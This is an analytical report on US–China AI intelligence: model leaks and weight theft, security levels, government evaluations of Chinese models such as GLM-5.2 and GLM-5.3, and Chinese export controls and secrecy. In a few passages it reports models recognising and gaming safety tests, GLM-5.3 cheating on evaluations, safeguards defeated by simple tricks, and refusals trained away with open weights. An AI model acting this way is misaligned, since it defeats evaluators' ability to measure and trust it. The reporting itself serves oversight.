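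Companies also leak information by mistake. In March 2026, Fortune found an unpublished announcement on a publicly accessible part of Anthropic's website. It described a model called Claude Mythos as the most capable the company had built. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up the site, and announced the model the following month. For a few weeks, anyone who read the news could learn about an internal model that would otherwise have stayed secret. Days after the Mythos leak, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.

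Weights can also get out by accident or because someone with access shares them. Early in 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. The damage was small because LLaMA was not the most capable model of its time and Meta later chose to release its successors openly, but Meta could not recall the copies.

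### How well the companies guard their models

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest kind of attack that a company at each level should usually be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the company should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
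| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state cyber agencies on routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights. It judged that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that the hardware and isolated networks needed for it might take around five years to develop. China's services would presumably give a frontier model high priority, so a company below level five could not be confident of keeping them out. (Some supporters of MAIM would stop short of that level on purpose, to let rivals see in.)

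In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protection for its most capable models. It designed the protection to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but did not claim it would stop a state that specifically targeted the company. This protection corresponds roughly to RAND's level three.

A more recent assessment, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), comes from RAND and the security company Irregular, some of whose staff also worked on the 2024 scale. It draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research. It concludes that AI companies, governments and other users of AI have yet to adopt systematic security practices, and that states pose threats that no company can handle alone. The specialists gave the highest importance to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets.

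The paper's list of priorities is also a rough guide to what is missing. Confidential computing, which protects weights even while a chip is using them, ranks fourth, and tamper-resistant hardware for storing them ranks eighth. RAND had recommended both in 2024. Irregular sells security assessments and could profit from some of the recommendations. The paper discloses this conflict, and RAND asked independent reviewers to consider it. OpenAI did move work on its Astra model into more secure environments in August 2026, and it traced the hidden recorder to a suspect within days. But the protection that RAND thought necessary against the most capable states still seems to be some way off.

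The American government has been slow to help, according to several former officials who spoke to the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, as saying that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at companies with frontier models. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". He blamed the shift to counterterrorism after the attacks of September 2001, which drew resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms.

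Ben Buchanan, who advised Joe Biden's White House on AI, said that espionage targets now especially include private companies, and that AI would change how governments detect human spies. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought many American states were poorly equipped to track Chinese espionage. The White House has told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI but, according to Defense One, has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum research.

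These witnesses know how counterintelligence works, and their agreement across administrations carries some weight. But they mainly described China's motives and America's lack of preparation rather than what China has taken.

### How much may have reached Beijing

The public evidence shows attempts and weaknesses. It does not show what Chinese leaders actually know.

The most alarming claim is that foreign states already steal the weights of frontier models regularly. Mahmood takes it from a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which attributed the belief to unnamed insiders. The report also includes a joke among researchers at one American developer that their employer was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all of its work. Insiders may know of breaches that their companies have kept quiet, or they may be repeating one another's suspicions. No public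 case confirms a Chinese theft of weights from a leading American developer.

The lag of Chinese models doesn't rule out that Beijing has stolen the weights of a leading American model. It could use stolen weights for hacking or military research without giving them to Chinese companies, in which case the models those companies release would look the same as if there had been no theft. It would also have good reason to keep the theft secret.

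Mahmood also points to the number of Chinese researchers in American AI. By a 2022 estimate, about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, and Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. That gives Chinese intelligence services many people to approach, some with relatives in China whom the authorities could pressure. But a degree from a Chinese university doesn't show that a researcher is a Chinese citizen, let alone a spy, and the estimate doesn't measure how many researchers have been approached or have agreed to cooperate.

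The known cases are a lower bound on theft, and nobody outside the intelligence services can say how much more there is. Court cases overrepresent thieves who were careless or unlucky, such as Ding, who had boasted to investors about what he could copy. A professional operation would try to leave no evidence. Companies may also have reasons to keep a breach quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023.

Information can also reach China without reaching its leaders. As far as the court could establish, Ding aimed to build a business. Documents in a start-up's files, or answers from Claude in MiniMax's training data, could improve Chinese technology without anyone in the Politburo learning how close an American company was to automating its research.

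## What Chinese AI developers publish

American analysts can download the weights of most leading Chinese models because the developers post them online, while Chinese analysts cannot lawfully obtain the weights of the best American models. It is therefore wrong to call China opaque when it comes to individual models, although the weights reveal much less about the company that trained the model or the officials it deals with.

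### What the developers release, and why

The GLM models come from Z.ai, a Beijing company that researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019 as Zhipu AI. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it posted the weights on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart. SemiAnalysis notes that Z.ai chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or resell the model. Z.ai also publishes slime, its software for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

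*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an earlier model in the series, explains how the company reorganised that stage so that its chips spend less time idle. American companies usually keep such details secret. A foreign engineer can learn something from the report about why the model improved, and try the same method.

Z.ai has not disclosed how much data it used to train GLM-5.2 or how it collected and labelled that data, according to NVIDIA, which offers the model to its customers. Most Chinese models called open source likewise have public weights but private training data.

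Giving a model away can make commercial sense for a company with few chips. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which a company's free models attract users, whose improvements help the company and attract more users. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Chinese customers are also reluctant to pay for software, so a company gives up less revenue at home by releasing its model's weights. Foreign customers who would not send data to a Chinese server can run the model on their own servers.

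Government policy encourages openness. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees say state investors and subsidised compute help leading developers survive heavy losses. They think Beijing wants to make foreigners dependent on Chinese models. Luong does not settle whether China prefers openness or has adapted to a shortage of chips.

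Either motive could weaken. A company that has won its customers has less reason to give them its next model. The House committees report that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. American access to Chinese weights therefore depends on decisions that Chinese companies and officials can reverse.

### What a rival can do with the weights

An agency that has the weights can run any test without the developer finding out or interfering. Its copy also stays the same, so the agency can repeat a test a year later.

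Testers can do less without a model's weights, as the British and American tests of Kimi K3 showed in July. Moonshot AI had launched the model but not yet posted its weights, and because of how the company hosted it, UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests. They estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models.

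Retraining a model can reveal abilities that don't show up under ordinary questioning. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal may hide what the model could have done. Anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, which the House committees estimate takes a few thousand dollars of compute. A tester can also train the model on a few worked solutions to a type of problem. If its scores on such problems then rise by much more than those few examples could explain, it probably had the ability already.

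Access to the weights also lets researchers study the calculations inside a model as it runs. This may help outside testers deal with the growing problem of models recognising tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly the American level within a few months. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. With the weights, researchers can look for internal activity that accompanies such remarks, suppress it and see whether the model behaves differently. The method is imperfect, and it requires access that customers of closed models do not have.

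Open weights also help an analyst estimate how much compute a developer used. A common approximation for the main stage of training is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *T*,

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations and *T* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. *N* is the number of parameters, or individual weights, that the model uses for each token. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion at a time, and Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. Luong lists 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, from the American company xAI, which is roughly 70 times the figure for GLM-5.

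An analyst can get *N* from the published model but has to rely on the developer for *T*. Z.ai has not disclosed *T* for GLM-5.2, so an estimate for that model would be partly a guess. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, failed runs and experiments, so the company's total compute use must be higher.

### How the US government tested GLM-5.2

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has tested leading Chinese models since 2025. In November 2025 it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. It checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results.

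For the American models CAISI had to use the developers' services. It tested their abilities on versions without the companies' external filters, which could otherwise have blocked some answers. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
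| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software tools in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models score so high in mathematics and science that those tests barely distinguish them. Their scores differ widely on PortBench and ExploitBench. CAISI has never published PortBench, so developers cannot have trained their models on its problems, as they may have with public tests.

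To combine many tests into one measure, CAISI gives each model a level of ability, *θ*, and each task a level of difficulty, *δ*. The probability *p* that the model completes the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)).

A computer finds the values that best fit all the results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI then rescales ability so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance of completing a task, a model rated 400 points higher would complete it about 91 percent of the time.

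By this measure GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

Z.ai had claimed that its GLM-5.2 model fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on a secret software test of its own. Outsiders cannot rerun that test, and CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China. But many of CAISI's other tests are public, and anyone with enough chips can repeat them on the same weights.

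British government testers got similar results for hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months by which open models trailed in the first nine months of 2025. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the models, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open ones.

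Small differences in scores between such tests deserve little weight. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24 percent in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 later in July. The stated error on the first figure was 0.9 points, so differences in set-up probably explain some of the gap.

Private companies reached more mixed conclusions. In Semgrep's test of finding one common software flaw, GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent, ahead of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Code at 37 and 28 percent. Semgrep's own system scored higher, but it used a workflow designed for the task, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Irregular ran its own copy of the model for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and found that it did best on tasks with clear boundaries and less well on attacks with several stages and on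 open-ended research.

It is harder to establish how Z.ai made such rapid progress. Researchers at Graphistry, another security company, suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that distillation is not the main reason Chinese labs keep up. The answer would affect American forecasts, because a developer that depended on copying would find it hard to overtake the models it copied. Researchers can look in the weights for similarities to American models, but they would struggle to prove where the similarities came from without the training data.

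### What outsiders found in GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws, scoring 84.5 percent against 83.8 on a benchmark called CyberGym. It was weaker at turning flaws into working attacks. Baptista and Chen report that it scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, against 78.0 for Mythos 5. In six hours it completed 130 attack-development tasks, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

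Outside tests broadly support the claim of a large improvement. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double the previous model's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 is also about two and a half times CAISI's score for GLM-5.2, though the two organisations may have run the test differently.

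Anthropic's staff reached a similar conclusion in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They write that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could in April. In simulated tests, simple tricks defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the comparison of safeguards favours its own products, but its account of the model's hacking ability fits Z.ai's figures.

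The House committees concluded from such evidence that Americans can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 a little more than six months behind. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since both put the best open Chinese model some months behind the best American ones. The committees relied on the comparison with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months before GLM-5.3, whereas Epoch AI combined several tests.

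High scores can also mislead if a model cheats. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the model succeeded in some multistage attacks but broke the testers' instructions in other evaluations. An analyst who looked only at the final answers could have overestimated the model's abilities.

### What a release leaves out

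CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.3 about five weeks after the model's announcement, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 took a week. The detection time *D* can therefore be short for a released model. But these intervals are measured from the day the developer chose to announce the model, and the company may already have been using it internally for months.

A release also doesn't show what the company is training next. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that the Chinese may well have excellent private models and that Americans would be arrogant to assume otherwise, though he had no particular model in mind (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*). Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. A company that releases models this often has little time to keep each one private, but it could be running a separate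 project it never intends to release.

Outsiders cannot tell from one model's weights how many chips its developer owns, how many other models it is training or who its customers are. The House report has an annex on Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force of the Chinese military. Investigators cannot learn about any relationship between the two by testing GLM-5.3, even if the military uses the same model.

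### Closed models and the draft export controls

Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. Baidu released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in 2025, but its larger successor, ERNIE 5.0, is closed, according to the Chinese magazine 南风窗, in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026). ByteDance has sold its main Doubao models without releasing their weights. Alibaba did the same with Qwen3-Max in 2025, although 南风窗 mentions an open version of the later Qwen3.8-Max.

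The government may restrict access further. In June 2026 Chinese officials began private talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about foreign access to the most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the best future models inside China.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. The draft is milder than the strictest of those options. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through an API. It would also exempt ordinary apps and websites, and technology that developers have already made public. Until the final rules take effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies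 in advance.

南风窗 reports that a model's core technology would come under the restrictions if it met any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters. The exemption for public technology covers the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the size limit but ranks in the top ten. The exemption covers it too, because its weights are already public.

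The draft would also prohibit some exports entirely. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or central government work. Developers would probably not have released such systems anyway, so this part of the draft would do little to reduce what American analysts can learn.

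They could lose much more if the rules applied to new open-weight releases. A model is not public until its developer posts the weights, so posting them might count as an export. AsiaOne reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that the ministries expect to review at least some of them. Beijing could then stop a release before any foreigner had a copy. The top-ten condition would cover most of the models an American agency would want to examine, including any that reached the top ten with as little compute as GLM-5 used.

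If Beijing used that power, foreigners could keep the weights they already had, but those models would soon be out of date. American analysts would have to study newer Chinese models as customers, which is how Chinese analysts lawfully study Claude and GPT today.

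## What the Chinese state's role hides and what it cannot hide

American analysts who have a Chinese model's weights still need to find out who gives the developer orders, what its researchers are working on and how much compute it has. The term "state-integrated" covers several different arrangements in Chinese AI, and some of them hide very little of this, although writers who use the term often imply that Beijing can hide all of it.

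### Ownership and the Party

The state's formal stake in a leading developer can be tiny. Until 2026 DeepSeek had taken no outside venture capital and relied on money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also started. In June it raised about 50 billion yuan, including 20 billion that Liang was to provide himself (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). Other investors had to buy into a partnership that Liang manages. EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* reports one exception, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which put 1 billion yuan directly into DeepSeek, kept its voting rights and avoided a five-year ban on selling. Its investment was about 2 percent of the money raised and roughly 0.3 percent of the company's valuation of more than 330 billion yuan.

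State money has become more important since then. DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more in October, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. The title of Chen (2026), *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, suggests that the pattern extends well beyond DeepSeek.

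A small stake can also bring more influence than its size implies. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any company that has at least three Party members. Foreigners can often find out that an official sits on a board or that a company has a Party committee, but not normally what the official asked for or what the committee discussed.

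Some developers' finances are fairly open. Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses described their investors, losses and spending on compute. DeepSeek is not listed and publishes much less, so outsiders learned the terms of its June funding round from people who spoke to reporters.

### Intelligence and counter-espionage law

Article 7 of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work and to keep its secrets. An intelligence agency could therefore ask a lab for an internal model or for help from its staff, and the staff could not lawfully tell anyone. The law does not name the agencies it empowers, as the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* points out, so its text does not show which agencies might be working with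 a developer.

Under the duty to assist, Beijing can enlist AI companies in secret, but there is no public record of how often it does. American agencies can also compel companies to help and forbid them to talk about it, but an American company can challenge such an order before an independent judge. Chinese companies have no comparable protection.

Counter-espionage law does more to discourage people from talking to foreigners. The *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) obliges all enterprises to guard against espionage and stop it. Espionage used to mean obtaining or passing on state secrets or intelligence. The 2023 revision added other documents, data and materials "related to national security interests", which the law does not define, according to Faegre Drinker's *China Enacts Updated Counterespionage Law Increasing Risks for Multinationals Operating in China*.

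Under China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, an engineer who describes a computing cluster to a foreign consultant cannot be sure whether that is a crime, so the safest course is to say nothing. In March 2023, a few months before the revision took effect, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained its five Chinese employees. Such firms interview former staff and suppliers for foreign clients. Without those interviews, analysts have fewer ways to check a Chinese company's claims about itself.

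### Limits on travel

China has long restricted foreign travel by executives of state companies and by scientists in sensitive fields. In 2026 it extended these restrictions to private AI developers. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Employers have asked some of them to hand over their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

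New Chinese border rules took effect on 15 September. Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) describes them as barring citizens from leaving if officials consider them a threat to the security of national technology. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) describes a narrower power to stop people who have broken technology export or import rules and endangered industrial or technological security.

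Reports emerged two weeks later that some executives' spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. 黃 (2026) notes in *怕都跑去美國？* that this was not a general ban and that it was unclear whether the families of all restricted staff were affected. Officials plan to extend the restrictions to more people over time, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

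These limits eliminate conversations at foreign conferences and the easiest opportunities for an intelligence service to approach a researcher outside China. They also make it harder for researchers to defect with their families. But if foreign agencies learn who needs permission, they have a list of the people China considers most important. The policy may also encourage ambitious researchers to leave early in their careers, before the rules apply to them, although they would then know fewer secrets.

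### Closed databases and military purchases

Much of what foreigners know about Chinese technology comes from ordinary records. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that China had restricted overseas access to several databases, including Wind, a financial data service that includes company registration records. CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, also cut off foreign universities from some of its collections, including dissertations and conference papers. Researchers abroad lost a convenient way to trace a company's shareholders or see which laboratory had trained its engineers.

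Anyone inside China can still look up much of this material. Intelligence services can probably get it too, so the restrictions harm universities and think tanks more than they harm those services.

Military procurement notices were another useful source. In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 purchasing records that the Chinese military and state defence companies had published the year before. Such notices can identify the buyer, the supplier and the product. According to the Wall Street Journal, reports like the center's helped prompt Beijing to close off data. Even when the notices were easy to get, they left out classified purchases, where evidence of a secret military model would be.

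### Whether China has a secret national project

The laws would matter most if Beijing were using them to conceal a single national drive for superintelligence. But Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). He said they are not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most mental work. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) also concludes that China is betting on wide use more than on having the best model.

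Published policy alone is weak evidence of whether Beijing has a secret project, because a government with one would have good reason to publish the same plans. The companies' behaviour is better evidence. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu compete for the same users and engineers, and several of them publish methods that the others can copy. A government preparing a single large project would be tempted to pool the companies' chips and staff, but there is no public sign that Beijing has done so.

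The state also does not seem to know everything its developers do. InternetUA, citing Gizmodo, reports that China's internet regulator was investigating in September whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed their users' requests to Claude. Officials who closely directed the labs' work would not need an investigation to find this out.

Other evidence points the other way. Some of the companies want AGI even if the ministries do not. Liang repeatedly told DeepSeek's investors that he remained committed to AGI, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The travel limits on private researchers resemble those a government might place on scientists in a weapons programme. The draft export controls would ban exports of AI agents that serve national defence, so officials presumably expect such agents to exist.

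A shortage of compute is the best reason to doubt that a secret project could be far ahead of China's public developers. If China has about a fifth of Google's AI computing power, as in the estimate Mahmood cites, a project that took a tenth of China's compute would have about 2 percent of Google's total. A project that took half would have 10 percent, but Chinese companies' own research would suffer badly. Outsiders might still miss the secret project, because Chinese developers already complain of a chip shortage that is widely blamed on American export controls.

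Instead of starting a separate project, Beijing could let private companies compete and then take control of the best one when it came close to a breakthrough. This would require no new construction and would give foreigners little warning. They might notice that a developer had stopped releasing models or that its researchers had stopped publishing, but a commercial decision to keep a model closed would look much the same. Based on the public evidence, a large secret project is unlikely to be under way already, but a late takeover is harder to rule out.

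Foreigners can also mistake their own inattention for Chinese secrecy. When DeepSeek's R1 model shocked American investors in January 2025, JPMorganChase said it revealed how much competition had been "happening out of view". Yet DeepSeek had offered a preview of R1 two months earlier, and in December 2024 it had published a detailed report on the model it built R1 from. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites later analysis concluding that simple extrapolation of known trends could have predicted R1's performance.

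### The chip-making machine in Shenzhen

China has shown that it can hide a large technical programme. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* described a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen that had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. These machines use light to print the fine circuits of the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

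Former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse-engineering the company's machines. One recruit received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside the laboratory he recognised old colleagues who were also using false names. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across the country. It keeps its teams apart so that no team knows what the others are doing, and limits phone use among those with the most sensitive tasks. Many employees sleep on site and cannot go home during the week.

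These measures hid the result better than the plan. China had said publicly that it wanted to make its own advanced chips. Huawei recruiters had been approaching ASML's Chinese employees since at least 2020. A research institute that worked on the machine's optics advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography specialists on its website. ASML's former head of light source technology had moved to another institute, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

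An analyst who collected these clues could have concluded that China was trying to build an EUV machine, but not that it had a prototype generating light. In April 2025, when the prototype was probably already running, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

The secret came out because two people with knowledge of the project gave Reuters most of the details on condition of anonymity, and others confirmed parts of the account. The Chinese authorities did not respond, and outsiders cannot inspect the machine. The sources are more believable because they also described the project's shortcomings. They said the prototype had not produced a working chip, that its optics were still inferior and that 2030 was a more realistic target than the government's 2028. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) cites a China watcher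 who suggested that the Dutch authorities were guilty of a "massive security failure", because so much of the knowledge had come from ASML.

The team finished the prototype early in 2025, and the public learned of it roughly nine to eleven months later. A similar delay in discovering an AI project would leave a rival little or no time to sabotage it, even if breakout took a year. Intelligence agencies may have known about the machine before the press did.

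The laboratory's prototype fit on one factory floor, but a bid for superintelligence would probably need several very large data centers, which are harder to hide. An AI project's hiring could be easier to hide, though, because the project could grow inside an existing company with the staff already there and would not have to recruit dozens of people from a single foreign firm.

### What is hard to hide

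A large data center needs a substation, heavy power lines and rows of cooling equipment, all of which commercial satellites can photograph. Its builders must hire contractors and get approval for its energy use. In China, many of these builders are local governments or state-owned companies that invite bids publicly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that American intelligence could follow Chinese AI by estimating the power that data centers draw from the grid and by tracking chip smuggling.

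In July 2025, Bloomberg News used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to identify plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers, mostly in Xinjiang. It could not establish that the chips had arrived. Two former American officials told Bloomberg there were probably only about 25,000 such chips in all of China. The documents were good evidence of where companies were building and what they hoped to buy, but not of how many chips they had.

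Supercomputers are an earlier example. By 2021 China had built at least two machines that could perform a billion billion calculations a second, but had not entered them in the public ranking of the world's fastest computers. Foreign specialists learned of them anyway, partly because Chinese scientists wanted credit for their research and published papers on calculations they had run on the machines.

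A photograph of a data center gives only a rough idea of its compute, because the chips inside vary. Chan notes that Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting large numbers of them, which uses more energy. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system used about 2.3 times as much power per calculation as Nvidia's nearest equivalent. Two buildings with the same power supply could therefore differ in compute by more than a factor of two. Many of the chips may also be idle. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that up to 80 percent of the country's new computing capacity was unused.

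Spreading a project over many ordinary sites would make it harder to find, but it would slow down training because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Each site would also still need power and equipment.

### How much compute China has

No public estimate of China's total compute has a reliable margin of error. The figures below cover different parts of that total. The first is from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the second is from a Commerce Department official who testified to Congress in June 2025. Chan reported the two 2026 figures. The last is from Epoch AI.

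| Quantity | Estimate | Range or main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Huawei's output of AI chips in 2025 | At most 200,000 | No lower limit |
| Huawei's output of its Ascend 950PR chip in 2026 | 750,000 | An expectation, with no range |
| Cambricon's deliveries of AI chips in 2026 | 500,000 | A company plan, with no range |
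| China's share of the world's AI supercomputing power, March 2025 | 15 percent | The data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total |

Estimates of chip smuggling vary the most. The top of the CNAS range is at least twenty times the bottom, and the CNAS central estimate for 2024 alone is more than five times the number of restricted chips that officials quoted by Bloomberg thought were in China. Smugglers use shell companies and false paperwork, so investigators know mostly about the shipments they have caught.

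Domestic production is uncertain for a different reason. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy EUV machines, so they print fine circuits in several passes on older equipment, which spoils many of the chips. They hope to increase their output of advanced chips about fivefold within one or two years. Chinese companies made 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, and about half of those came from Huawei, according to figures Chan cites from the research firm IDC.

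An analyst who wants to estimate a factory's output has to multiply several uncertain numbers. Let *W* be the number of silicon wafers that the factory processes in a year, *d* the number of chips that fit on each wafer and *y* the yield, or the share of chips that work. If each finished processor contains two chips, the number of processors is

*N* = *W* × *d* × *y* / 2.

About 80 large AI chips fit on a standard wafer. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield, the share of chips that work, had risen from about 20 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year. If each processor used two chips, 50,000 wafers would produce 400,000 processors at the lower yield and 800,000 at the higher one. If the wafer count could also be off by 25 percent in either direction, the range would run from 300,000 to one million. The processors would also need high-speed memory, which export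 controls have made scarce, so some might sit in a warehouse.

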